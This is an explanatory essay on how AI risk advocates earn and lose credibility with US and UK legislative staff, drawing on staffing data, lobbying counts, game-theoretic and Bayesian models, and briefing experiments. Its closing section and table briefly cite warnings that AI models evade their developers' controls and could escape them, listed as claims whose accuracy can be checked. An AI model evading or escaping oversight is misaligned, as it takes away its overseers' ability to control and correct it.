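# How AI risk advocates earn, lose and try to buy credibility with legislators and their staff

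## How legislative offices get information about AI, and what credibility with them means

AI risk advocates are people and organizations that urge legislators to act against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The harms they describe include weapons built with AI's help and the loss of human control over AI systems. Their proposals range from modest measures, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, to licences for developers of the most capable models. Most of the groups are young. TIME reported in 2024 that two of them in the United States, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had first disclosed federal lobbying in 2023.

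Legislators cannot check most of what AI risk groups tell them, or most of what AI companies say in reply. Specialists disagree about whether a model would deceive its operators and how soon a more capable one will arrive, and the companies that would be regulated hold much of the best evidence. Legislators therefore have to decide whom to trust when they vote. A common opinion in Washington is that a source earns credibility over years, by being right repeatedly and dealing fairly with both parties, and loses it when aides leave or a legislator is voted out. Others think a new group can gain credibility quickly through hard work, a famous scientist, a few well-connected hires or campaign money. AI risk groups have tried all of these in the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the California legislature.

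### Who does what in a legislative office

The House of Representatives has 435 voting members and the Senate has 100. Each member has a personal office of aides who work only for that member, some in Washington and others in the home district or state. These aides have no standard job description because members have broad discretion over how they run their offices. The Congressional Research Service, an agency that does research for Congress, used job advertisements to find out what aides do. Its *Congressional Staff* (2020) covers 704 advertisements for 33 job titles, most of which fall under legislation and oversight, media, constituent service, or office administration.

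Advocates usually deal with a legislative assistant, who covers several subjects, meets with outside groups and briefs the member before votes. The legislative director supervises the legislative assistants and helps the member choose which bills to sponsor. Neither job normally requires technical training. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* reports median House pay of $78,605 for a legislative assistant and $120,715 for a legislative director, in 2025 dollars.

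Committee staff draft most serious legislation. A committee has a majority staff, which answers to the chair, and a minority staff, which answers to the senior member from the other party. The House committee posts that the Congressional Research Service tracks include staff directors, counsel and professional staff members. Counsel are lawyers who turn policy ideas into statutory text and negotiate over it. Professional staff members follow a subject, often for longer than anyone in a personal office does. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. For an advocate with a particular bill, the trust of one majority counsel can therefore matter more than the trust of a dozen aides in personal offices. Akash Wasil's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* recounts 50 to 70 meetings with staff in 2023. When a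 reader raised the role of committees, Wasil agreed that the committee process is extremely important, especially for anyone pushing specific legislation.

Congress works on a two-year cycle. Voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate in November of even-numbered years, and a new Congress convenes the following January. The 120th begins in January 2027. Party leaders assign committee seats, chairs set their agendas, and less time remains for serious work as the next election approaches. A bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of the two years dies, and its sponsor has to introduce it again. Lawmakers also attach many provisions to large annual bills and drop many of them late in the bargaining. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports, for example, that lawmakers dropped provisions from the fiscal 2026 defense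 authorization that would have limited sales of AI chips to China. An answer to committee counsel can change a law only while the text is still open.

An office in the UK Parliament is smaller and does different work. Members of Parliament (MPs) typically have three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who gave the briefings for the campaign group ControlAI. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four staff, and some members of the House of Lords have none. UK ministers and their civil servants also prepare nearly all the bills that become law, so an MP's aide seldom drafts legislation as a committee counsel in Washington does. An advocate who convinces a backbench MP can hope for a parliamentary question, a speech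 or a signature, but only rarely for a clause in a law.

### How much time and knowledge an office has

For *Congressional Brain Drain*, Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019. Most of those who managed policy portfolios had only one or two years of experience on Capitol Hill, and roughly a third of legislative staff had served for less than the length of one Congress. The average legislative staffer worked on two to six issue areas every day, and more than 65% of staff worked at least 50 hours a week. Staff had no accessible training in particular issues. Longer-serving aides knew measurably more about procedure and important policy topics, whatever their assignments.

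House payroll records since then suggest that offices have become more stretched. Awan calculated in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that legislative staff now supply about 21% of workforce capacity in House offices, while interns and other temporary staff supply about 19%. An advocate's email may well reach someone who will leave at the end of the academic term. The number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides, the permanent posts where congressional careers usually start, fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025.

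House committee staff, who matter most for the text of bills, gained experience between 2006 and 2016. The Congressional Research Service found that their median time in post rose by six months or more for nine job titles and held steady for the other four. In members' own offices, it rose for three titles and did not change for 13, so inexperience there looks like a standing condition rather than the result of a long decline.

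The share of an aide's week that goes to AI is much harder to establish, and the available figures come from advocates. The executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, estimated that the average congressional staffer may have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. He had a reason to stress the shortage, since his organization existed to address it. The average also combines aides who handle technology for members of the relevant committee with staff who manage calendars. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, one 45-minute briefing, the length ControlAI asks for in the UK, would take more time than the average staffer has for AI in a year.

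García Martínez of ControlAI judged that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of these had done little more than use a chatbot for a basic task such as help with a speech. She thought their staff knew slightly more, though one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. This is also an advocate's estimate, based on meetings with a little over 70 people between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, and all had agreed to a briefing on AI risk. The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because people who accept such an invitation may know more than their colleagues, if the subject interests them, or less, if they want help.

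Both estimates are probably out of date. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from October 2026, cites a count of at least 99 bills relating to AI in the current Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework for advanced models that runs to nearly 270 pages. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, on the aides who now come to him with no instructions beyond "my boss wants to do something on AI". Staff surely spend more than half an hour a year on the subject by now, but they may not understand it any better, because there is also more to learn.

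### In-house research and outside groups

Congress has its own researchers. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes. In 1972 Congress also created a specialized office for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years, ranging from quick reactions to long studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. Republican and Democratic chairs could both rely on the findings because members of their own party had approved them. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, about $45 million in today's money.

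In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team to take on part of this work, and the team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but doesn't fully replace the closed office. He said lobbyists, companies and outside groups fill the remaining gap, and legislators lack a broker who can tell them what a visitor has left out. Kosar has long advocated reviving the closed office, so one should expect him to criticize its successor. But the gap he describes is hard to dispute, because companies can offer AI specialists pay that Congress could not match.

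The outside groups include AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and older technology companies, all of which lobby for themselves. Trade associations and the US Chamber of Commerce represent whole industries. Other companies lobby because they use AI or worry about it, and in 2023 these included a payment card company and a drug maker. Trade unions, civil rights organizations and universities lobby too, and think tanks offer analysis, sometimes without registering as lobbyists. AI risk advocates are a small part of this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported $80,000 of lobbying in 2023, while Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million across all issues that year.

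OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics, counted 158 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. A later OpenSecrets analysis, published by Truthout as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*, also found a sharp increase in 2023; through much of the 2000s and early 2010s, only a few lobbyists had mentioned AI in their filings. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted more than 1,000 organizations in 2025, up from just over 300 in 2022. Its totals are not comparable with those of OpenSecrets because its search also covered data centers and autonomous vehicles. It found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had worked on these issues at least once, and that corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings. Growth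 continued in the first quarter of 2026, when more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026).

These counts measure how many organizations write "AI" on a disclosure form, so they miss AI lobbying that goes under another name and include firms for which AI is one of many issues. They are also a poor measure of how busy aides' schedules have become. Two congressional staffers told TIME in 2024 that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that everyone who came in now wanted to talk about AI. If that still holds, a new AI risk group competes less to get a meeting than to be believed over visitors the staffer already knows.

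### Credibility, access, influence

Credibility is a legislator's or staffer's readiness to act on a source's claim without checking it. The act can be small, such as copying a figure into a memo, adding a question to a hearing script, or telling the member that a clause will not work. Standing is the credibility a person or organization has across all legislative offices at a given time. A group can be highly credible to one legislative assistant but have almost no standing because nobody else has heard of it.

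Credibility depends on the claim as well as the source, so calling a source credible is incomplete without saying on what subject. Hammond points out that Nvidia employs plenty of chip experts and also sells the chips whose export Congress wants to regulate. A sensible aide might accept the company's word on how a chip works but discount its view on whether the export rule is wise.

The definition of credibility should exclude cases where an office would have acted the same way if a stranger had made the claim. Aides who have no time to check claims will act on them from almost anyone, and an aide whose boss already opposes a bill will welcome any statistic against it. The source has not earned credibility in either case.

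Access, influence, expertise and fame resemble credibility, but an advocate can have any of them without it. Access means getting a meeting, a call or a reply, whether or not the office believes the advocate. Influence means getting a legislator to do something they would not otherwise have done. Expertise is knowledge of the subject, which an aide often cannot judge. Fame is public recognition, and a famous advocate may or may not be able to answer a technical question from committee counsel.

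A group that every office receives politely and then ignores has access but no influence, and it may or may not have credibility. The aides may disbelieve the group, or they may believe it but have no bill, no committee seat and no instruction from the member to act. Their courtesy makes it hard to tell which. Wasil thought his meetings had gone reasonably well, but noted that staffers are supposed to be kind and will not tell a visitor that he wasted their time. García Martínez observed the same politeness in the UK and dealt with it by asking each lawmaker for something specific, in her case support for a public statement on extinction risk. An advocate can then learn something from a refusal, because the lawmaker has declined a definite request that was easy to grant.

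Some lobbyists can always get a meeting even though nobody believes them, but pure examples are rarer than the stereotype suggests. One congressional staffer told TIME that a technology company will push back whenever anyone proposes something mandatory. A staffer who expects this discounts the company's arguments before the meeting starts. The lobbyist may still get what the client wants, because the office needs to know which provisions the company will fight, and it believes the lobbyist completely on that. This influence comes from a credible threat, not from trust in the lobbyist's account of AI. But another staffer in the same article called the technology groups by far the best at lobbying on AI, partly because their people understood the technical details of their brief.

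Suppose every committee counsel would take a certain professor's word on chip design, but none of them ever calls her. By the definition, she has credibility, and perhaps high standing, but no access or influence. The main weakness of defining credibility as a readiness is that it can exist for years with nothing to reveal it. An advocate who says "they respect us on the Hill" may be in the professor's position or may be wrong, and only the behaviour of legislators and their staff can show which.

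### Which signs are worth believing

Advocates describing their own progress most often mention four kinds of behaviour. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest evidence of credibility.

| Sign | What it costs the office | What could produce it without credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting | Part of an aide's afternoon | Courtesy, curiosity, an advocate's persistence |
| A public endorsement | The member's name, and some risk of criticism | A view that the member already held, or a popular cause |
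| An accepted edit to a draft bill | Drafting time and renegotiation with other offices | Wording whose merit the aide can see by reading it |
| An unprompted request for advice | Reliance on an answer that the office may be unable to check | A shortage of other people to ask |

New groups publish their meeting counts more readily than any other figure, but these mostly measure effort. García Martínez advises relentless follow-up and reports that it works, which makes a meeting weaker evidence of anything besides persistence. The offices that are easiest to meet with may also have the least power over the bill in question. Within a meeting, she looks for better evidence, such as an offer to introduce the advocate to a colleague or to sponsor an event in Parliament. An introduction in particular puts the lawmaker's own reputation with that colleague at some risk.

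An endorsement can mean that a legislator signs an advocate's statement, or that a bill's sponsor lists an advocacy group among the bill's supporters. Signing carries political risk, while listing a group carries almost none because sponsors collect such names. Ranking endorsements below edits is open to argument, because signing a warning of human extinction may well be riskier for a politician than accepting a technical amendment. People told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never sign a statement as strongly worded as its own, but about one in three of those it briefed did. Still, a signature can express conviction about the issue, or respect for the scientists who have said the same thing, without any particular trust in the group that brought the statement.

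An accepted edit is closer to the work of legislation. The Center for AI Policy, for instance, counted three draft bills that offices changed at its suggestion. Edits are good evidence of influence if nobody else had proposed the same wording. They are weaker evidence of credibility than they seem, because an aide who can see that a two-line amendment closes a loophole doesn't have to trust whoever suggested it. An edit is better evidence of credibility when its value depends on a fact the aide cannot verify, such as whether a threshold of computing power would cover only the intended models.

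An unprompted request is the strongest of the four, because the office has chosen whom to rely on, from everyone it could ask, before it knows the answer. The calls Hammond describes are of this kind. They should still count for somewhat less, because he also says that technical talent is scarce in Washington, especially on the right, so an aide may have only one person to call. A second request is better evidence of credibility than a first, because the office has had time to find out whether the first answer held up.

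Stronger signs of credibility are harder for outsiders to see. Anyone can look up a press release, but almost nobody outside the office can see a phone call from committee counsel. The staffer has no reason to confirm the call, and federal lobbying disclosures do not record who approached whom. Most of what outsiders know about the stronger signs comes from advocates who need to impress their donors. A careful reader will treat such reports as unverified claims and give more weight to those that name the bill or the office.

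### Person, organization or cause

In daily practice, legislative staff trust individuals. A legislative assistant remembers who took the call the night before a markup and whether the number they gave was right. The lobbying market is consistent with this. The staffer who praised the technology groups told TIME that their money buys experienced lobbyists with more extensive networks on the Hill, which implies that the networks belong to the lobbyists and that companies pay to use them. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025 and 6,110 separate lobbyist-client pairings, or about 1.7 clients per lobbyist. These facts show more directly that access is personal than that trust is, because an aide who has known a lobbyist for ten years may take every call and still want a second opinion.

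An organization can have credibility apart from that of its individual staff, and the Congressional Research Service is the clearest example. Aides usually do not know who wrote one of its reports, but they rely on it because the agency has worked for both parties for generations. An outside group can come close to this if it becomes known for a method or a habit of care that lasts through staff turnover. A two-year-old group with a handful of employees mostly has the credibility of those employees.

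An advocate's credibility also depends on the reputation of the cause. Wasil said a polite staffer would never tell him that a meeting had left a worse impression of AI safety as a whole, and he assumed that one clumsy advocate could hurt the others. García Martínez felt that a policy advisor at a civil society organization lacked the perceived credibility to argue unaided that AI poses an extinction risk, so she opened with a statement signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. The cause's reputation probably matters most when an aide is deciding whether to answer an email from an unknown group. It matters much less once the aide has dealt with the sender a few times and can judge from experience. Credibility based on that experience is the most reliable kind, but it is also the easiest to lose, because it lasts only as long as both the advocate and the aide stay in their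 jobs.

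## Why accurate information should build credibility over repeated dealings

The case for slowly earned credibility depends on what repeated dealings do to a source and to an aide. The argument has five premises:

1. Legislative staff need information from outside their offices.
2. They cannot verify most of it when they receive it.
3. They meet the same sources again.
4. They learn later whether some of the claims were true.
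5. They stop listening to sources that misled them.

If all of these conditions hold, a lobbyist who expects to come back next month usually loses more by lying than they gain. An aide who understands this can act on the lobbyist's word without thinking especially well of the lobbyist.

Staff need some outside information, though perhaps less than lobbyists suppose. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, point out that an undecided legislator already has committee reports, party whips' reports, colleagues' advice and calls from the White House. These may be enough for a yes-or-no vote, but writing an amendment or preparing for a hearing requires more detailed information.

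In a survey reported in LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018), most staffers agreed that their office or committee had the skills to draft legislation and oversee the executive branch. But people tend to rate their own offices generously, and an aide can draft well without knowing whether a claim about toxicology is true. Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, asked 26 current and former senior staffers where they would look for information on industrial "forever chemicals", genetically modified organisms and climate change. All had drafted science legislation, yet most did not understand the three subjects well enough to approach them differently.

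Professional lobbyists specialize in a few issues and deal with many of the same people for years, so repeated meetings are more common for them than for a volunteer who flies in for a day of meetings.

Staff can check some claims much sooner than others. They can check a lobbyist's count of committee votes by the end of the markup. A claim that a definition accidentally covers hospitals may take a few weeks, until the hospitals' lawyers have read the bill. A prediction that a rule will drive investment abroad may take ten years, and economists will still disagree about it. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are an extreme case of slow feedback.

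### Why a false friend may tell the truth for years

The economist Joel Sobel formalized this reasoning in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a listener must decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain. The informant may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Talking takes no effort and no contract binds either of them, so the informant can show reliability only through their actions. The two deal with each other for a fixed number of rounds, some of which matter much more than others. In each round, the informant makes a report, the listener acts on it or ignores it, and the listener then finds out whether it was true.

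A friend tells the truth, so the first lie ends the listener's trust, and an enemy has to choose when to tell it. Suppose a lobbyist with hidden aims expects two routine questions from a committee counsel and then one about the final text of a bill. A successful lie is worth 1 to the lobbyist on a routine question and 10 on the final text. The lobbyist loses 1 with each truthful answer, since the office then acts against the client's interests. Lying immediately gains 1 and nothing afterwards. Telling the truth twice and then lying gains 10 minus 2, or 8. The lobbyist will therefore answer the routine questions accurately and lie about the final text. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on persuasion over time, similarly describes how the desire to look like a friend can make even an enemy truthful.

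Even a hostile source answers routine questions correctly, so the counsel can rely on those answers but can't use them to judge the source's character. In the example, a friend and an enemy give identical answers to both routine questions. An accurate answer is evidence of friendship only if an enemy might have lied at that point, so a long record of small facts proves less than it seems to. An advocate who volunteers that a study favouring their own bill is weak has given better evidence of honesty than one who has supplied ten correct bill numbers.

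In practice, lobbyists seldom know which round will be their last. A lobbyist with twenty years of career ahead has a lot to lose by misleading an office, even over a major bill, while a group whose funding runs out in December has less. The incentive to mislead should be strongest when a single bill matters more to the source than everything that might come after it. Some AI risk advocates see AI legislation in roughly this way, and a suspicious aide could hold that against them even if they have never misled anyone.

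An advocate may also not know whether an office shares its aims. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses repeated communication in which the listener knows how far the two sides' interests conflict and the informant does not. When the potential conflict is large, the stakes rise over time. This gives both sides a reason to begin with minor questions, although pretending also requires the least sacrifice on such questions.

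### How much one error costs

A small calculation shows how quickly accuracy could build belief if staff did check. Suppose a staffer meets an unfamiliar source who is either straight or slanted. A straight source is right on 95% of the claims the staffer can check, and a slanted one on 70%. The staffer starts at even odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, has the staffer multiply the odds after each check:

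new odds = old odds × (chance of this result from a straight source ÷ chance of it from a slanted source)

An accurate claim multiplies the odds that the source is straight by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. A false claim multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth. Starting from even odds, five accurate claims raise the odds to about 4.6 to 1, a probability of 82%. One false claim then cuts the probability to 43%, below the initial 50%. Six accurate claims multiply the odds by about six, so one false claim roughly cancels them.

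| Claims checked so far | Odds that the source is straight | Belief that the source is straight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 accurate | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |
| 5 accurate, 1 false | 0.77 to 1 | 43% |
| 10 accurate | 21 to 1 | 95% |
| 10 accurate, 1 false | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| 10 accurate, 2 false | 0.59 to 1 | 37% |

A longer record gives a source some protection. After ten accurate claims, a source can make one mistake and still look more credible than an unknown one, but a second mistake leaves it looking less credible. An honest newcomer can lose credibility through bad luck, since it has a 23% chance of making at least one error in its first five checked claims.

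The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the slanted source is careful and gets 90% of checkable claims right, five accurate claims raise the staffer's belief that the source is honest from 50% to only 57%. Sobel's patient enemy would get even more of them right. In a field where honest experts are often wrong, a source loses less credibility for an error but also gains less for a correct claim.

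The staffer's starting belief matters too. One Democratic staffer told Kirshenbaum that people come in all day with a crisis and that "95% of the time they're not telling the truth". The staffer was presumably expressing exasperation, not reporting a measured rate. But a staffer who initially thought only one visitor in five was honest would be just 54% confident in a visitor's honesty after hearing five accurate claims from them.

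The model leaves out a lot that would matter in a real office. It treats all errors alike, although an aide will forgive a wrong date sooner than a wrong account of what a clause does, and will probably think better of a source who calls back to correct the mistake. It also doesn't account for omissions, although a lobbyist can get every checkable statement right and still mislead an aide badly by leaving out a study with contrary findings. Finally, it assumes that the aide remembers every result, has no stake in the answer, and cares only whether the source is honest.

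### Lobbying as free labour for allies

Staff also care about getting their work done. Sobel's theory allows for this, since an informant can become credible by performing useful services as well as by supplying accurate information. Hall and Deardorff go much further and argue that most lobbying is not an attempt to persuade anyone.

Researchers have noticed since the 1960s that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and comparatively little with the undecided. Hall and Deardorff argue that this makes sense if the lobbyist's purpose is to help an ally do more rather than to change minds. A legislator has to work to influence policy, and has too little time and staff to work on every issue they care about. A lobbyist concentrates on a few issues and has time to give the office policy analysis, political intelligence such as a count of likely votes,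 and labour such as a draft speech. Hall and Deardorff call this help a subsidy. In economists' terms, it relaxes the legislator's budget without changing their preferences.

What a lobbyist gains from helping an office depends on the kind of help. If a lobbyist provides material for a speech the member was going to give anyway, the aide saves an afternoon but may spend most of it on other issues. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, which requires the recipient to contribute something too. For example, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, the member likes it, and an aide drops other work to develop the details and find supporters. The office then spends more of its own time on the lobbyist's issue without anyone having changed their mind.

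Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with committee posts and professional staff, leave opponents alone, and seldom approach uncommitted members, who might waste the help. It also predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer, which would explain why offices regularly call think tanks and nonprofits to testify. The theory fits these patterns better than the idea that lobbyists buy votes or sway the undecided. But Hall and Deardorff built it partly to explain patterns that others had already found, so the fit is weaker support than a successful new prediction would be.

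If they are right, a new AI risk group needs much less of a track record than the five premises imply, at least with its allies. An aide whose boss already wants an AI bill can see that the group wants one too, and that shared goal is a reason to trust the group at the first meeting. But this trust does not extend to offices with different goals, so a group could become indispensable to a dozen sympathetic members without gaining the trust of anyone else.

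Accuracy still matters between allies, because an aide who borrows a lobbyist's analysis will have to defend it to hostile colleagues. Hall and Deardorff write that lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill and that lesser deceptions can make one lose access. They make this claim in a footnote that cites earlier scholarship but does not count the lobbyists to whom this happened. Most people who work around Congress would probably agree with the claim, but it rests more on professional lore than on measurement.

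### What happened when researchers briefed legislators

Political scientists have run a few experiments on whether briefings change what legislators do. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment with 76 members of a US state legislature and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators in person, one at a time, on randomly chosen bills. The research sheet for each bill listed its sponsors and described the problem, the current law and the cost. The staffer made clear that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. Because the bills were chosen at random for each legislator, a difference in support between briefed and unbriefed bills could be attributed to the briefing.

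The briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%. This increase was small in absolute terms because few members cosponsor any given bill. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) puts it at about five percentage points, in a legislature where nearly 10% of members cosponsor the average veterans' bill. The effect was largest on bills that a legislator already leaned towards, as one would expect if information mostly helps people act on existing views.

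It also helped the staffer that legislators had few other places to learn about these bills. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had earlier abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. An aide in Congress who wants a briefing on AI, by contrast, has many sources to choose from.

Zelizer's experiment showed that legislators respond to information from a trusted insider. In 2016, Camp and colleagues ran another experiment in the same legislature, with 81 members and 16 veterans' bills, to test whether the source matters. The caucus staffer briefed some legislators, and a citizen advocate gave the same information to others. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature. He had interned there and still attended its Veterans Caucus, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

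Legislators supported 26.7% of the bills on which the staffer briefed them, 13.5% of those on which the advocate did, and 16.3% of those on which they received no briefing. Camp and colleagues conclude that the staffer's information was influential, and suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than outside advocates. Their adjusted figures support this only weakly. By chance, the staffer's briefings had covered two bills that were popular anyway. After they adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1), and the advocate's was minus 1.2 (standard error 2.1). Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the gap of about five points between them could also easily be due to chance.

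The other three experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* took place in a northern state, where two lobbyists for colleges emailed around 200 legislators about higher education funding and asked them to post support on Twitter. The lobbyists had no detectable effect, but hardly any legislators in any group posted, which would have made an effect hard to see.

The same lobbyist contacted mostly the same legislators in two successive years, which allows a comparison between repeated contact and none. Legislators lobbied both times endorsed the programmes 1.2% of the time, and those lobbied neither time 2.4%. With 85 observations in each group, that is one endorsement against two, too few to show that persistence fails. The emails also gave legislators no chance to find out whether the lobbyist was reliable. A proper test would have one group of lobbyists mislead offices at random for several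 years, and few would be likely to volunteer.

### How staff say they choose whom to believe

Interviews come closer to the question of trust, though they rely on what people say about themselves. Kirshenbaum, a former Senate staffer, interviewed people from 15 Democratic and 11 Republican offices between March and September 2022. Trust and relationships came up in 25 of the 26 conversations. The longest-serving staff relied most on colleagues, committee staff and industry lobbyists, while those with less than three years in their roles were the most likely to use the internet and Congress's research agencies. This pattern would fit the idea that repeated dealings build credibility, but it could also arise simply because staff need several years to build up contacts.

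Other findings from the same interviews fit less well with the idea that accuracy builds credibility. Party recommendations also came up in 25 conversations. Kirshenbaum ranked ten sources of scientific information by how often and how favourably staff mentioned them, and party leadership came first. Committee staff, the internet, constituents, colleagues and government research services followed. Industry lobbyists were seventh, ahead of academic scientists, think tanks and, in last place, non-governmental organizations. It is hard to explain by scientific reliability alone why lobbyists with a financial interest ranked above academic scientists.

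Usefulness explains part of it. One Republican staffer described calling lobbyists to get information quickly and in a form he or she could understand, including what it meant for the constituents of science committee members and whether it fitted the president's budget request. A chemist may know far more about a pollutant but be unable to answer the last two questions. Staff also complained that scientists did not understand how Congress works, and several thought nonprofits were chasing donations.

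The low rank of nonprofits conflicts with research from the 1990s, cited by Hall and Deardorff, in which citizen groups believed that a reputation for accuracy gave them an edge over business. Both findings may be right, because the groups were describing their own strengths, and a few respected organizations can do well in a category that staff generally distrust. Kirshenbaum's ranking also comes from a small sample, recruited through her contacts and their contacts, and she did the interviewing and most of the coding herself. The order near the bottom could well change with another 26 people.

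A 2016 survey of senior congressional staff raises a harder problem for the claim that offices learn who is reliable. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) found that staffers systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions on policy, even on prominent issues such as raising the federal minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. Staffers who relied more heavily on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions of constituent opinion.

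This is a correlation. The groups may distort how offices see their constituents, or offices that already misread their constituents may prefer those groups. Both explanations fit poorly with the idea that accurate information builds credibility, because public opinion is one of the easier things to check, and the staff with the most distorted picture of it still relied on those groups. But an office may value a group only for its sound information on tax law, for example, even if the group leaves it with a poor sense of what voters think.

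### Whether offices check, remember and punish

None of these studies measured how often an office later checks whether a claim was true. Suppose an aide learns the truth about one claim in ten, and an advocate makes two claims a month. The five checks in the worked example would then take 50 claims, or a little over two years. Given the short tenures that Furnas and LaPira found, many aides would leave before they had learned much about any advocate's accuracy.

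Aides don't have to check a group's claims alone, because opposing lobbyists have a strong incentive to find an error and report it to the office the same day. Accuracy is therefore most valuable where both sides have money and staff, as they now do in AI legislation. These checks aren't random, since opponents choose which errors the office hears about. A small group whose bill threatens large companies can expect those companies to read its briefing papers more closely than the aides do.

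One weakness in this argument is that aides who leave Congress take with them their memory of who was right. *Expertise Acquisition in Congress* (Fong, Lowande and Rauh, 2023) reports that when a member loses or retires, only 30% of that member's staff still work in Congress at the end of the following year, compared with 68% for members who win.

Reputation can outlast one aide's memory if staff talk to one another. A Democratic staffer with 12 years' experience told Kirshenbaum that a large part of the job was asking senior colleagues whether something sounded right. Zelizer found that legislators also get information secondhand. Those who shared an office with a colleague briefed by a staffer responded nearly 80% as strongly as if they had been briefed themselves.

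However, second-hand opinion can reward connections rather than accuracy. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) studied the letters that members send colleagues to gather support for a bill. It found that endorsements from particularly well-connected interest groups helped bills gain cosponsors, and were a strong cue early in the process for members with limited information. A group may be well connected because it has been right for years, or just because it is large and old.

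Punishing a source for misleading an office hurts the office as well as the source. An aide who stops taking calls from the only lobbyist who understands a pipeline rule has to work out the rule alone. The aide may reasonably decide to keep listening but discount what the lobbyist says, so a misleading source can keep its access for a long time.

Some offices do not want a correction. A Democratic staffer told Kirshenbaum that the team looked for science and experts to support the party's position, including claims that were a stretch or inaccurate. A Republican said that politics drove decisions more than evidence did. Offices also choose whose views to seek. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, found from interviews and a survey of staff that congressional offices solicit views from stakeholders as well as responding to constituents who write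 in. An aide who wants support for the office's position may keep calling a slanted source that supplies it on time rather than a scrupulous one that adds caveats.

One of the 16 bills in Zelizer's experiment had drafting flaws, and the staffer criticized it in the briefing. Legislators who heard that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill and less likely to vote for it. The staffer worked for a caucus that existed to help veterans, so legislators had no reason to suspect the staffer of hostility to the cause. This is only one bill, but it suggests that legislators will accept bad news from a source whose aims they share, which is also when Sobel's theory implies they should.

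All five premises seem to hold best for the political information that lobbyists trade every day. One Democratic staffer with 17 years' experience told Kirshenbaum that good industry lobbyists are worth their weight in gold because they say plainly what the client thinks and what deal it can accept. An aide cannot look this up, but usually learns within days whether it was true, and has a personal reason to remember if it was not. The premises are much less likely to hold for claims about what a law or a technology will do several years from now, and an advocate's accuracy about votes and deadlines is poor evidence of good judgment about such claims.

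## Whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk can build a record of accuracy

An AI risk advocate meeting with a legislative aide may say that the law leaves some whistleblowers unprotected, that AI could soon help amateurs make biological weapons, that models evade their developers' controls, and that all this could end in human extinction. A committee lawyer can check the claim about the law within days. Nobody would survive to confirm the claim about extinction, so a record of accuracy has to come from the other claims.

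| Kind of claim | Example | When it can be checked | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about law or technology | Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection | Within days or weeks | Committee counsel, independent engineers, opposing lobbyists |
| Near-term forecast of capability | Within three years AI may supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon | On the date named, if there is one | Developers, and testers with access to the models |
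| Warning about behaviour | AI systems will escape the controls placed on them | When it happens, in a test or in use | Developers first, and outsiders if developers disclose it |
| Claim about extinction | Advanced AI could kill everyone | Never, in any useful sense | Nobody, though anyone can examine the argument |

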